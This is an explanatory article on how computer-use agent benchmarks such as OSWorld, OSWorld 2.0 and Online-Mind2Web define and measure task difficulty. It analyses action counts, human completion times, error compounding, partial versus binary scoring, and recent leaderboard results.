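# How computer-use agent benchmarks grade task difficulty

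## Computer-use tasks and what a difficulty tier says about them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software, mainly through the windows, buttons, menus and fields of a graphical user interface (GUI). It views the screen, moves the mouse and types, much as a person would. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Many benchmarks also group tasks that their designers consider similarly hard into difficulty tiers, usually labeled easy, medium and hard. Designers do not agree on what these labels measure. A "hard" task can be one that needs many clicks, takes people a long time, or keeps defeating agents.

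OSWorld, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, has 369 tasks for an Ubuntu desktop (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, *OSWORLD*, 2024). They cover web browsing, email, office documents, image editing and work that spans several applications. The median task takes a person about two minutes. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, came out in June 2026 with 108 tasks, each a complete job, such as filing an expense claim using evidence scattered across emails, bank records and an earlier report. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

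### How an agent works through a task

Every attempt is a loop, and each pass through it is a step. The agent gets an instruction in ordinary language and a view of the screen, responds with an action, gets a new view, and continues until it stops or reaches the step limit. Some set-ups let the agent send several actions per step, so a hundred steps can include several hundred actions.

Xie and colleagues describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer has a full state $s_t$, which includes every file, setting and open program. The agent sees only an observation $o_t$ of that state, which can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text listing of on-screen elements, of the kind screen readers use), or both. Its action $a_t$ moves the computer to a new state $s_{t+1}$. An action can be a click at a given pixel, a key combination or some typed text. OSWorld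 adds three special actions: WAIT, DONE, and FAIL, which the agent uses to declare a task impossible. Some tasks are impossible, and FAIL is the correct answer for those.

A short example from XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) shows the parts of a computer-use task. The instruction is to copy the screenshot 1.png from the desktop to the cursor's position. This requires a starting state, so a set-up script first opens a document in LibreOffice Writer and presses the down key eight times, which leaves the cursor on the ninth line. The agent might then open the Insert menu, choose the image, confirm, and send DONE. A checker script then examines the final state of the computer. For a document task, it would typically fetch the saved file and test its contents. The steps the agent took do not affect the score.

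The last part is the step limit, which was 15 in the original OSWorld experiments. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces official results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.9% of the tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. So some of the tasks that looked too hard for this model at 15 steps only needed more steps.

Checkers also have faults. Another OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, but doesn't make clear whether the empty line between them should be double-spaced too. XLANG Lab decided that both answers are correct, one of more than 300 issues it addressed in a 2025 repair of the benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. The checker had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of the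 runs, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken, which can't be distinguished from a very hard task in a table of success rates.

### What tiers are for

The most common reason to have tiers is to show where performance drops, which an average hides. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports overall completion rates of 13.0% for GPT-5.5 and 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. Grouping the tasks by expected human time shows that the two models completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes and that no model in the comparison completed any above 163 minutes.

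An easy tier is also useful to people who build weaker agents. MiniMax M3 and Kimi 2.6 each completed five of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, or 4.6%. With so few successes, a real improvement can go unnoticed, because one lucky run shifts the score by almost a percentage point. The developers would learn more from a subset on which their agent succeeds perhaps half the time.

Difficulty tiers can also help keep versions of a benchmark comparable. Websites change and designers fix mistakes, so a benchmark can unintentionally become easier. In the 2025 repair, XLANG Lab mostly changed the checkers and left the tasks alone, so that old and new scores would stay roughly continuous. When designers do have to replace a task, they can use another of the same tier, but only if the tier has a definition that someone can apply to the new task.

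Tiers can also help in choosing training tasks. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its attempts earn. If the reward is pass or fail, the agent learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, because every attempt earns the same reward. The useful tasks are the ones it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these change as the agent improves.

A benchmark can have no hard tasks left for the best agents. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. For those agents, the tasks form a single difficulty tier. The testers reviewed a range of ways to make the tasks harder and found none that was fair and still separated the top models on browser use.

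### Structural, human and agent difficulty

Structural difficulty depends on properties of the task itself, such as the number of actions it needs or applications it involves. Human difficulty is measured by how long people take or how many of them succeed. Agent difficulty is measured by running a specified set of agents and recording how often they succeed or how far they get. OSWorld bases its difficulty levels on human completion time, while OSWorld 2.0 tags tasks by the kinds of demands they make.

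The three can rank the same task differently. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes a booking task in which pop-ups move around the page. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev quotes the instruction for what appears to be the same task: go to a hotel's booking page, select the Deluxe Suite, and stop before the personal details. The task involves one website and a few clicks, so it would rank near the bottom of any structural scale. A person would probably find it somewhat harder than the click count suggests, since the pop-ups get in the way. It could rank near the top for an agent that works from still screenshots, because the button may move between the screenshot and the click. This ordering is inferred from the task's design, but it fits the broader finding in *OSWORLD 2.0* that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents.

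A task can also take a person more work than it takes an agent. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, programming interfaces and direct file operations. An agent that works this way may need only one short script for a repetitive job that takes a person hundreds of clicks.

Agent difficulty is also the least stable of the three. When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model solved 12.24% of its tasks and people solved 72.36%. Two years later, the best agents solve well over 80%. Despite repairs, the tasks are largely the same, just as long and about as demanding for a person. Difficulty also varies between agents at any one time. On tasks that need visual and spatial precision, *OSWORLD 2.0* reports partial scores of 51.2 for GPT-5.5 and 43.9 for Claude Opus 4.7. On tasks where the agent has to know when to ask the user, Opus 4.7 leads 52.0 to 43.1. That comparison covers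 only six tasks, so the size of the gap is not very reliable.

### Binary completion, partial score and the current results

How hard a task looks also depends on how the benchmark awards credit. Each OSWorld 2.0 task has a list of weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average, and the checker tests the final state against all of them. Let $w_j$ be the weight of checkpoint $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the final state satisfies it and 0 if not. The partial score for the task is

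$$\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

and the benchmark's partial score is the average of this over all tasks. Binary completion is stricter. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines it, a task counts only if every checkpoint passes. An agent that satisfied 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary completion of zero.

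More detailed scoring does not always produce higher scores. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 subgoals across more than 300 tasks, instead of on the end state alone. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, lower than its 83.4% on OSWorld.

OSWorld itself reports a success rate. Most tasks are graded pass or fail, but a few checkers, such as those that compare documents, can award a fraction of a point. In Yutori's copy of the official results as of August 7, 2026, Intelligence-Indeed Agent scored 90.2%, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent is a framework that wraps models in a fixed workflow and can also run code. All three scores are above the human figure of 72.36%, though that figure dates from before the repairs. The scores may also cover slightly different sets of tasks, since XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site lets testers leave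 out eight Google Drive tasks and run 361.

When OSWorld 2.0 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with 20.6% binary completion and a 54.8% partial score. Completed tasks account for 20.6 points of the partial score. The other 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks the model did not complete, so it earned an average of about 43% of the available credit on those tasks.

Within months, companies were reporting figures between 60% and 78%. These are partial scores, and comparing them with the 20.6% makes progress look far faster than it was. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev identifies both as partial scores on a subset of the benchmark that runs offline. It also classes the 70.6% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 as a partial score, averaged over five runs.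 According to Steel.dev, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both metrics and warns that the run used modified tasks and grading. The table adds results, as of early December 2026, from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark.

| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Reported by | Listed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
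| Claude Opus 4.8 (best at launch) | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's authors | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not published | 62.6% | OpenAI | Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | not listed | 70.6% | Anthropic | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra (offline subset) | not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI | Steel.dev |
| Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (modified tasks) | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic | Steel.dev |
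| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel AI | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 (higher of two entries) | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 (lower of two entries) | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI | Snorkel AI |

*AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) called the 73% partial score of Sai, an agent from the company Simular, a success rate and concluded that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could run without human intervention. Sai finished 28.25% of them. By the same arithmetic as above, Sai and Claude Fable 5.1 both got about 62% of the available credit on the tasks they failed. Nearly all of Fable's lead in partial score therefore comes from finishing more tasks, although the two agents' tasks were not quite the same.

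The best binary result on record is 44.33%, a little over twice the launch figure, but the exact number is not reliable. Snorkel AI lists two runs of Claude Opus 5 with the same effort setting and tools that differ by 13 points in binary completion, and it doesn't explain the gap. The runs may have used different versions of OSWorld 2.0, as Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading. Neither leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

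## Number of actions

One way to grade a task's difficulty is to count the clicks, keystrokes and other actions it takes. This number is rarely clear from the instruction, so a human annotator has to do the task and count the actions. The count, called the task's reference length, is a measure of structural difficulty based on one route through the task.

### Reference length in Online-Mind2Web

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites and grades their difficulty only by the number of actions the annotator needed. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) call a task easy if it took at most 5 actions, medium if it took 6 to 10, and hard if it took 11 or more. This gives 83 easy, 143 medium and 74 hard tasks. VisualWebArena, another web benchmark, also uses thresholds on the number of actions.

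The rule is easy to apply, so Xue and colleagues can replace broken tasks with others of similar difficulty, as they plan to. They will probably need to, since 47% of the 650 tasks they checked from Mind2Web, the older dataset that supplied most of the benchmark, were no longer valid or had an outdated reference route. A task's action count applies to only one website, because the same goal can take far more clicks on a badly designed site. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains the benchmark, therefore asks testers to start each task from the specified site and not from Google.

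In the original 2025 experiments, people judged the runs of six agents. The average success rate fell from roughly 66% on easy tasks to 34% on medium tasks (a drop of 31.6 percentage points) and 19% on hard tasks (a further drop of 15.4 points). Xue and colleagues also built a deliberately simple search agent, which writes a Google query, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. On a sample of 100 tasks, it solved nearly 50% of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Reference length therefore helps separate tasks that need real navigation from tasks with a search shortcut. This shortcut can't explain the drop in the main experiment, because the six agents' prompts prohibited using Google Search.

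The tiers now barely separate the best agents. The table combines 2025 results from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* (2026) with newer ones from Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Careerflow runs the benchmark's human evaluations.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall | Listed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with GPT-4o | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 30.7% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% | 56.3% | Steel.dev |
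| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 77.1% | 71.3% | 55.4% | 69.0% | Careerflow |
| Navigator n1 (November 2025) | 90.1% | 76.2% | 71.1% | 78.7% | Careerflow |
| Navigator n1.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.3% | Careerflow |
| Hark Handoff | 100% | 95.04% | 100% | 97.67% | Careerflow |

Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 58 points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones. The gap for Navigator n1.5 was about 4 points, and Hark Handoff failed only on medium tasks. Yutori, the company behind Navigator, wrote in *What's New* in July 2026 that n1.5 had "effectively saturated the benchmark".

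### How small error rates compound

A simple model explains both the steep drop in 2025 and its later disappearance. Suppose an agent gets each action right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of finishing a task with $n$ actions is then

$$\text{success} = p^n$$

With $p = 0.98$, the agent finishes about 90% of tasks with 5 actions, 55% of tasks with 30 actions and 0.2% of tasks with 318 actions. The last two lengths match averages in *OSWORLD 2.0*, which gives about 30 steps for OSWorld and 318 for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0.

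If the per-action success rate $p$ rises from 0.98 to 0.998, success on a 15-action task goes from 74% to 97%, and the gap between 5-action and 15-action tasks shrinks from 17 points to 2. As agents become more reliable, success rates therefore converge quickly across the difficulty tiers of a benchmark with short tasks, but longer tasks would still distinguish between the same agents.

The formula also works backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action per step, averaging 318.4 actions per task. This implies

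$$p = 0.139^{1/318.4} \approx 0.994$$

or about one fatal error in every 160 actions. (The true figure under this model would be a little lower, because tasks vary in length and the short ones supply more of the successes.) The best agents in that comparison scored 79–83% on OSWorld. At about 30 steps per task, those scores imply a $p$ of 0.992 to 0.994, almost the same error rate. Taken at face value, agents do so much worse on OSWorld 2.0 simply because its tasks are ten times as long.

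That is a good fit for such a crude model, but it compares only two averages. The model also relies on assumptions that don't hold up well: that agents can't repair errors, that every action is equally likely to fail, and that failures are independent.

### Errors are repairable, uneven and clustered

OSWorld-Pro, the NVIDIA benchmark that scores subgoals, has the most useful data on how agents recover from errors. A subgoal is an intermediate result that the agent needs before it can continue, and a judge model labels whether each step makes progress toward one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that 86.5% of Claude Opus 5's steps made progress. If each step without progress had caused the task to fail, a run of average length, 76 steps, would have succeeded about 0.002% of the time, but Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks. An unproductive step isn't always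 an error, since the agent may be checking its work, but the agent clearly recovers from many unproductive steps.

OpenAI's Operator was an earlier example. Xue and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing an agent's number of steps by the reference length and averaging this ratio over the tasks the agent solved. Operator's average was 2.6, while the other agents' averages were about 1.0. Operator also had the highest success rate of the six agents, 61.3%, partly because it kept rechecking the requirements and correcting its search filters. Under the compounding model, the extra actions should have lowered its success rate.

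Agents seem to repair their mistakes less on longer tasks. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of every model's budget, even though uncorrected mistakes caused many failures. The assumption that errors are permanent may therefore be more accurate there than on OSWorld-Pro.

Actions also differ in how likely they are to fail. On OSWorld-Pro, 89.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's keyboard steps made progress, compared with 41.0% of the steps in which it dragged or moved the mouse. Its successor, Opus 4.8, made progress on 74.3% of its drag and move steps. A short task with one drag could easily have been harder for Opus 4.7 than a long task that required only typing.

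The results by tier on Online-Mind2Web also cast doubt on a constant $p$. Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved 90.4% of the easy tasks but 49.0% of the medium tasks, none of which has a reference length above ten. If every easy task took five actions, $p$ was 0.98, and the model should have solved about 82% of ten-action tasks. Even if the easy tasks averaged only three actions, the prediction is still 71%. So the medium tasks were probably harder per action as well as longer, and the tier labels partly reflect the extra difficulty per action even though they don't measure it.

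OSWorld-Pro tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average, and Opus 5 completed 85.6% of the feasible subgoals. If subgoals failed independently, it would have finished only about a quarter of the tasks, but it finished about three quarters. Its failures must be concentrated in a minority of tasks, which makes sense when each subgoal depends on the ones before it. GPT-5.6 Luna completed more subgoals (93.2%) but slightly fewer whole tasks (74.4%), because its failures, though fewer, were spread over more tasks.

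Failures on OSWorld 2.0 don't look much like independent errors either. *OSWORLD 2.0* finds that agents are mostly good at individual actions but lose track of constraints or miss information that arrives partway through a task. An agent that forgets a spending limit early on may click correctly for the next two hundred actions and still produce the wrong result.

The $p$ of 0.994 is therefore best read as an average that already includes repairs, clusters and differences between actions. It gives a rough idea of how much a particular agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer within a particular set, but not of how likely the next click is to fail.

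### What counts as an action

A more basic problem with $n$ is that it depends on the unit counted and on whether the agent batches its actions, sending several per step. *OSWORLD 2.0* tested two Claude models on the same 108 tasks with and without batching. The last two columns below show the compounding formula applied to its results.

| Agent and setting | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task | Steps per task | Implied $p$ per call | Implied $p$ per step |
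|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 190.5 | 190.5 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 481.8 | 103 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9% | 318.4 | 318.4 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 597.1 | 160.7 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 149.8 | 95.2 | 0.986 | 0.979 |

With batching, Opus 4.8 used about 482 tool calls in 103 steps. That was two and a half times as many calls as in its single-action runs on the same tasks, but only a little more than half as many steps. The implied error rate is 0.3% per call and 1.5% per step, so the same run looks five times less reliable when errors are counted per step.

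In the single-action rows, Opus 4.7 appears more reliable per action than Opus 4.8, although it completed fewer tasks. This is because Opus 4.7 took more actions to do the same work, and under the formula, each extra action that didn't ruin the task raises the reliability estimate.

Step limits have the same problem. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), a paper on managing the context of long agent runs, reuses the published 500-step results for OSWorld 2.0 and notes that GPT-5.5 batched several actions into a step, while the other models it lists took one action at a time. A 500-step limit allows at most 500 actions for an agent restricted to one per step, but would allow more than 2,300 at the rate Opus 4.8 batched them. A higher limit doesn't necessarily help, however. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

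Scripts change the count even more. Navigator n1 worked with clicks, typing and scrolling, while n1.5 can also run JavaScript on a web page. Yutori, the developer, reports that filling in a multi-page form now takes one step, and that extraction tasks that used to take 22 steps take 5. By Online-Mind2Web's cut-offs, that reduction would move an extraction task from hard to easy. Yutori's examples are probably favorable, since some tasks are hard to script.

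Counting only GUI actions can miss work that an agent does on the interface through code. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which covers agents that combine graphical interfaces with code, compared the tool use of two Claude models on 249 pairs of applications and platforms. Opus 5 averaged 179.6 calls to Bash, a command-line shell, and Opus 4.8 averaged 61.2. Their averages for dedicated GUI tools were nearly the same, at 108.1 and 106.3 calls. In one task, Opus 5 explored an editor's menus in batches with shell scripts, which a count of GUI calls would have missed, while Opus 4.8 opened the menus through separate desktop calls. The models ran under different software versions, so the comparison doesn't show why their tool use differed.

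An agent's step count also depends on whether it succeeds. Xue and colleagues found that Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Browser Use took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into unexpected pop-ups. Opus 4.7 failed 86% of its single-action runs on OSWorld 2.0, so most of the runs behind the average of 318 were failures. If designers used that average to define difficulty, and then used difficulty to explain failure, their reasoning would be partly circular because failing can itself add steps.

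### Minimal human routes and subgoals as units

Reference length avoids these problems because it counts a person's actions, so it is the same for every agent. However, it depends on the route that person chose. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives a minimal human route for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks in an attempt to remove this variation.

Many OSWorld tasks come from forum questions or tutorials. Where the source contained a solution, the annotators translated it into OSWorld's actions, and they worked out the other solutions by hand. Two computer science graduate students went through the dataset twice and checked each other's work. The team then performed every solution in the OSWorld environment to confirm that it passed the checker. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but, outside the operating-system tasks, excluded scripts unless the source used one, reasoning that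 a typical user wouldn't write them.

OSWorld-Human counts each route in two ways. The single-action count includes every action separately, while the grouped count treats actions as one step if a person could do them all correctly from the same view of the screen, such as clicking on a spreadsheet cell, typing a formula and filling the column. The average task in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc takes 13.6 single actions but 5.9 grouped steps. In the email program Thunderbird, where actions often open new windows, the averages are 9.6 and 8.8. Calc therefore has the longest tasks when measured in single actions, but Thunderbird does when measured in grouped steps. Under Online-Mind2Web's cut-offs, counting grouped steps instead of single actions would move the average Calc task from hard to medium. Grouped steps are probably the better measure for agents that batch actions well,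 because they count how often the agent has to look at the screen again.

The minimal number of steps for a task can also be used to measure how many steps an agent wastes. Abhyankar and colleagues found that the leading agents of 2025 took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. They proposed scoring each success as the minimal number of steps divided by the number the agent took, so an agent that takes twice as many steps as necessary gets half a point. UI-TARS-1.5 had the highest ordinary success rate of the 16 agents, 42.5%, but scored 23.7% on this measure with single actions. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 had a slightly lower success rate, 41.4%, but scored 28.2%. Counting steps can therefore change the ranking of agents as well as the ranking of tasks.

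OSWorld-Pro uses a larger unit, the subgoal. A language model splits each task into subgoals, and people check and correct the split. The benchmark excludes tasks whose subgoals don't depend on one another, such as opening a video and then an unrelated document. The number of subgoals stays the same when an agent batches its clicks or writes a script, but the number of steps varies a lot between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, and MiniMax M3 needed 21.2.

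Subgoals have no standard size, however. "Open the file" and "find the error in the budget" could each be one subgoal, and people could reasonably split the same task into six subgoals or fifteen. Wang and colleagues report excellent agreement between annotators about which subgoal a given step was aiming at, but the annotators were all working from the same split. Their agreement therefore doesn't measure whether two teams would divide a task the same way. A benchmark would need that consistency if it based its tiers on the number of subgoals.

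### Making tasks longer by chaining subtasks

Subgoals can also be combined into tasks of a chosen length. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to build more than 6,000 desktop tasks this way. One model generates a simple task to suit a random persona, an agent attempts it in at most 10 steps, and a verifier checks the result. If the agent only got partway, another model rewrites the task to match what the agent did. The system then generates a follow-up task that continues from the current screen, and repeats the process. A summarizer combines the first $n$ subtasks into a single instruction for a task at difficulty level $n$. Tasks at level 6 typically take 40 to 60 steps.

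In one example, the persona is a student at Kentucky Wesleyan College. At level 1, the agent has to search for the college's 2024 academic calendar. Level 2 adds finding the date of the graduation ceremony, and level 3 adds opening the calendar application. At level 4, the agent also has to scroll back through the calendar from March 2025 to June 2024. Level 5 adds creating a "Graduation Day" event with a note, and level 6 adds setting a reminder for one day before.

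AgentSynth tested four models on 50 tasks at each level:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 18% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Success clearly falls with length, though these models are old and ran without any extra software to help them. People solved 14 of 20 tasks at level 6. But the models' scores fall much more slowly than the compounding model predicts. If each subtask were as hard as the first and failed independently, o4-mini's 18% at level 1 would become about 3% at level 2 and 0.6% at level 3. Its actual scores were 14% and 10%. Most of the difficulty was probably already present at level 1. The models often misplaced their clicks and then repeated the same mistake,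 which is enough to fail even a one-part task. If a model could handle the software at all, another subtask likely reduced its chance of success relatively little.

The low scores are uncertain because each level has 50 tasks, so a score of 4% means two successes. Success was also judged by an automatic verifier, which was right in 89 of the 100 sampled cases that people checked. A few wrong verdicts could account for much of the difference between levels 4 and 6.

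More subtasks don't always mean more work, either. The level 4 instruction in the graduation example requires scrolling back through the months. Level 5 includes more subtasks, but the summarizer drops this detail and leaves only the request for the event, so an agent could jump straight to the date. But a shorter instruction can also be harder to follow, because the agent has to work out the missing steps for itself. Xie and colleagues rely on this effect to make their tasks difficult, so their levels change both the length of the task and the amount of guidance.

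Tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. Even at level 1, models did better on office and web tasks than on operating-system tasks, which need more precise mouse control. An unfamiliar interface can make even a short task hard, and the difficulty of long tasks can come partly from models having trained mostly on shorter ones.

How much extra actions add to a task's difficulty also depends on whether later steps rely on earlier ones. Renaming fifty files instead of five adds hardly any work for an agent that uses a script. In the graduation example, the agent has to copy the date from the college's website into the calendar, and if it reads the wrong date, the event will be wrong even if it does everything else correctly. OSWorld 2.0 includes a task only if its difficulty comes from steps that depend on each other, not from repetition or from joining unrelated subtasks.

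## Human completion time, and how well it predicts agent failure

Completion time includes work that an action count misses, such as reading a page, deciding what to do and searching for a menu item. It also measures clicking, typing and thinking on one scale. But it depends on who does the task and under what conditions, and benchmarks differ greatly in both.

### Whose time the benchmarks measure

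Xie and colleagues timed computer science students on all 369 OSWorld tasks. The students had basic computer skills but were new to the tasks and the software. Their median time was 111.94 seconds, and many tasks took them 900 seconds or more. On 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark of web tasks, the median under the same conditions was 35.38 seconds.

OSWorld 2.0 uses estimates for a skilled user instead. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, two annotators independently gave each task a range, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours. If they agreed, the midpoint of the range became the task's expected time. If they disagreed, the expected time was the geometric mean of the two midpoints:

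$$t = \sqrt{m_1 m_2}$$

For example, if one annotator chose 10–30 minutes and the other 2–5 hours, the expected time would be $\sqrt{20 \times 210}$, or about 65 minutes. The annotators probably knew the work well, since two people complete every task from start to finish during quality control. However, the ranges are coarse, so many tasks have exactly the same expected time.

The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes about 48 times as long as the median OSWorld task, but this ratio compares estimated times for skilled users on OSWorld 2.0 with measured times for students who were beginners on OSWorld. It would probably be larger if the same students attempted both benchmarks.

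OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 both use time to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard, but their cut-offs differ so much that a ten-minute task is hard in the first and easy in the second. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a Meta framework for describing what agents can do, proposes a third scale that covers everything from computer use to humanoid robots.

| Scale | Whose time | Levels |
|---|---|---|
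| OSWorld | Students new to the software, measured | Easy: under 60 seconds; medium: 60–180 seconds; hard: over 180 seconds |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Skilled user, estimated | Easy: under 30 minutes; medium: 30 minutes to 2 hours; hard: over 2 hours |
| ADEPTS | Competent person, active time only | Tier 1: under a minute; tier 2: up to an hour; tier 3: up to a day; tier 4: up to a week; tier 5: over a week |

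The ADEPTS examples for computer use include finding and highlighting a passage on a web page (tier 1), filling in a form (tier 2), comparing products across several shops (tier 3), editing a complex video (tier 4) and producing an animated short film (tier 5). Only active time counts, so a slow download doesn't move a task up a tier. An agent reaches a tier only if it also does well on all the lower ones. This rule assumes that shorter tasks are easier for agents, which is only partly true.

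### What a time means when half the attempts fail

The first OSWorld results broken down by tier are from 2024. The agent was GPT-4V, which worked from screenshots with numbered boxes drawn around on-screen elements.

| Tier | Tasks | Human success | GPT-4V success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 60 seconds) | 106 | 84.91% | 16.78% |
| Medium (60–180 seconds) | 148 | 81.08% | 13.12% |
| Hard (over 180 seconds) | 115 | 49.57% | 4.59% |

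The task counts are inferred from the percentages. Based on those counts, people would have solved 90, 120 and 57 tasks in the three tiers, or 267 of 369 in total, which matches the published overall rate of 72.36%.

Xie and colleagues describe the human decline as slight compared with the model's, but that depends on the measure. From easy to hard tasks, GPT-4V's success rate fell by almost three quarters and people's by about two fifths. In percentage points, however, people's rate fell more, by 35 points compared with 12 for GPT-4V. People's odds of success (successes divided by failures) also fell more, by a factor of 5.7 compared with 4.2 for GPT-4V. The 15-step limit probably also hurt GPT-4V more on the long tasks. Some of its few successes there may have been lucky, since an agent can pass an impossible task just by giving up.

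The human completion times may also be unreliable, because many come from failed attempts. The percentages are consistent with one recorded attempt per task, and 58 of the 115 attempts in the hard tier failed. So for about half of the hard tasks, the "completion time" is how long a student took to get the task wrong. A student who failed may have spent a long time searching without success, or stopped early after overlooking something. In the easy tier, students failed 16 tasks, each in under a minute.

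METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, has handled failed human attempts in two ways. For most of its own tasks, it takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This gives a real completion time but discards the evidence from failures. If only one of ten experts solved a task, and did so in 20 minutes, it would count as a 20-minute task.

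METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) instead lengthens the times of tasks that people often fail. For OSWorld, METR divided each task's time by the overall human success rate, 0.7236, which raises the median from 112 to about 155 seconds. This makes sense if people who fail start again and each attempt takes equally long, because with a success rate of $q$ they would need $1/q$ attempts on average.

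Applying a single success rate to all tasks is a rough correction, however. Using each tier's own rate would increase the easy times by 18% and double the hard times. The correction also works only if people notice that they have failed, and many of the students may have thought they had finished.

### Completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 by expected time

The full breakdown of binary completion by expected human time in *OSWORLD 2.0* uses five bins instead of the three levels:

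| Expected time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Human completion time made little difference for the two strongest models shown until it was well past 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 completed 6, 4 and 4 tasks in the first three bins, then 1 and 0 in the last two.

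The zero success rates on the 17 longest tasks are weaker evidence than they look. An agent with a true success rate of 16% would still fail all 17 about 5% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger because four models failed them all, but the models attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't independent.

Pass-or-fail scoring probably also makes the drop look steeper, because agents have more chances to miss a checkpoint in a long task. Partial scores stayed high even on the longest tasks.

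Newer agents complete far more of the benchmark. The best result so far is 44%, or about 48 tasks. Those could all be among the 70 tasks with expected times below 137 minutes, so the total alone doesn't show whether agents can now finish the longest ones.

### Comparing human and agent difficulty

*OSWORLD 2.0* also compares its three human levels with agent difficulty, which it bases on the mean partial score of five models. A task is easy for agents if the mean is above 0.7, medium from 0.3 to 0.7, and hard below 0.3. The paper calls these thresholds illustrative.

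Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the tasks that were medium for people and 44.4% of those that were easy. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, and the remaining 44.4% were medium.

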